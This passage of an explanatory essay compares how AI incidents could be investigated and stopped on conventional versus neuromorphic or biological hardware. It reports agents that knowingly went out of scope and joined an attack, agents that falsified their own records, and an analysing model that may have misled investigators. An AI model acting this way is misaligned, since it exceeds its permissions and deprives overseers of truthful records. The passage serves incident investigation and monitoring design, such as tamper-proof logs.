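To investigate the Hugging Face agents, Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could read that an agent knew it was out of scope and why it carried on. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that an inquiry into such an incident should establish how an agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A drone's network does not reason in words, so investigators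 would have to infer its reasons from its activity.

A digital neuromorphic chip can at least record that activity exactly. The Delft network has 28,800 neurons and runs about 200 times a second, so recording whether each neuron fired at each step would produce about 720 kilobytes a second, or less than 3 gigabytes an hour. Hala Point's 1.15 billion neurons, recorded at the same rate, would produce about 2.5 petabytes a day before compression. Engineers could replay the record to see which neurons fired before an accident, but they would still have to work out what the firing meant, because neurons aren't labelled with readable statements such as "this is out of scope".

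A similar attack would be harder to investigate if the system ran on less conventional hardware. OpenAI secured the weights of its research model after the attack, and it could test how the models behaved under different instructions. Investigators could not do the same with a nanowire network, because nobody can save its state, and a dish of living cells might change before the investigation ended.

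This difference depends on what a machine produces as well as on its chip. A language model could write out its reasoning on a neuromorphic computer just as it does on a GPU, and a conventional network that steers a car leaves no written reasoning. Text is also imperfect evidence. Wijk and colleagues had so much of it that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

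Neuromorphic machines could also be harder to stop. OpenAI could end its tests from one place, and the owner of a large neuromorphic computer could switch it off just as easily. But if a manufacturer sold 10,000 small neuromorphic sensors that ran for years on batteries and had no radio link, it would have to find each one to switch it off. Without a radio link, though, the sensors couldn't share a message board, so a fault would be less likely to become a coordinated attack.

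Engineers could keep some of the advantages OpenAI had by recording and checking what a machine does instead of what it thinks. After the attack, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on some of the agents' transcripts, and it flagged many of their dangerous actions. A similar program could check every command that a spiking chip or a culture of neurons sends to a motor or a network. Some of the Hugging Face agents managed to falsify their records, so the log should be kept where the machine cannot write to it.
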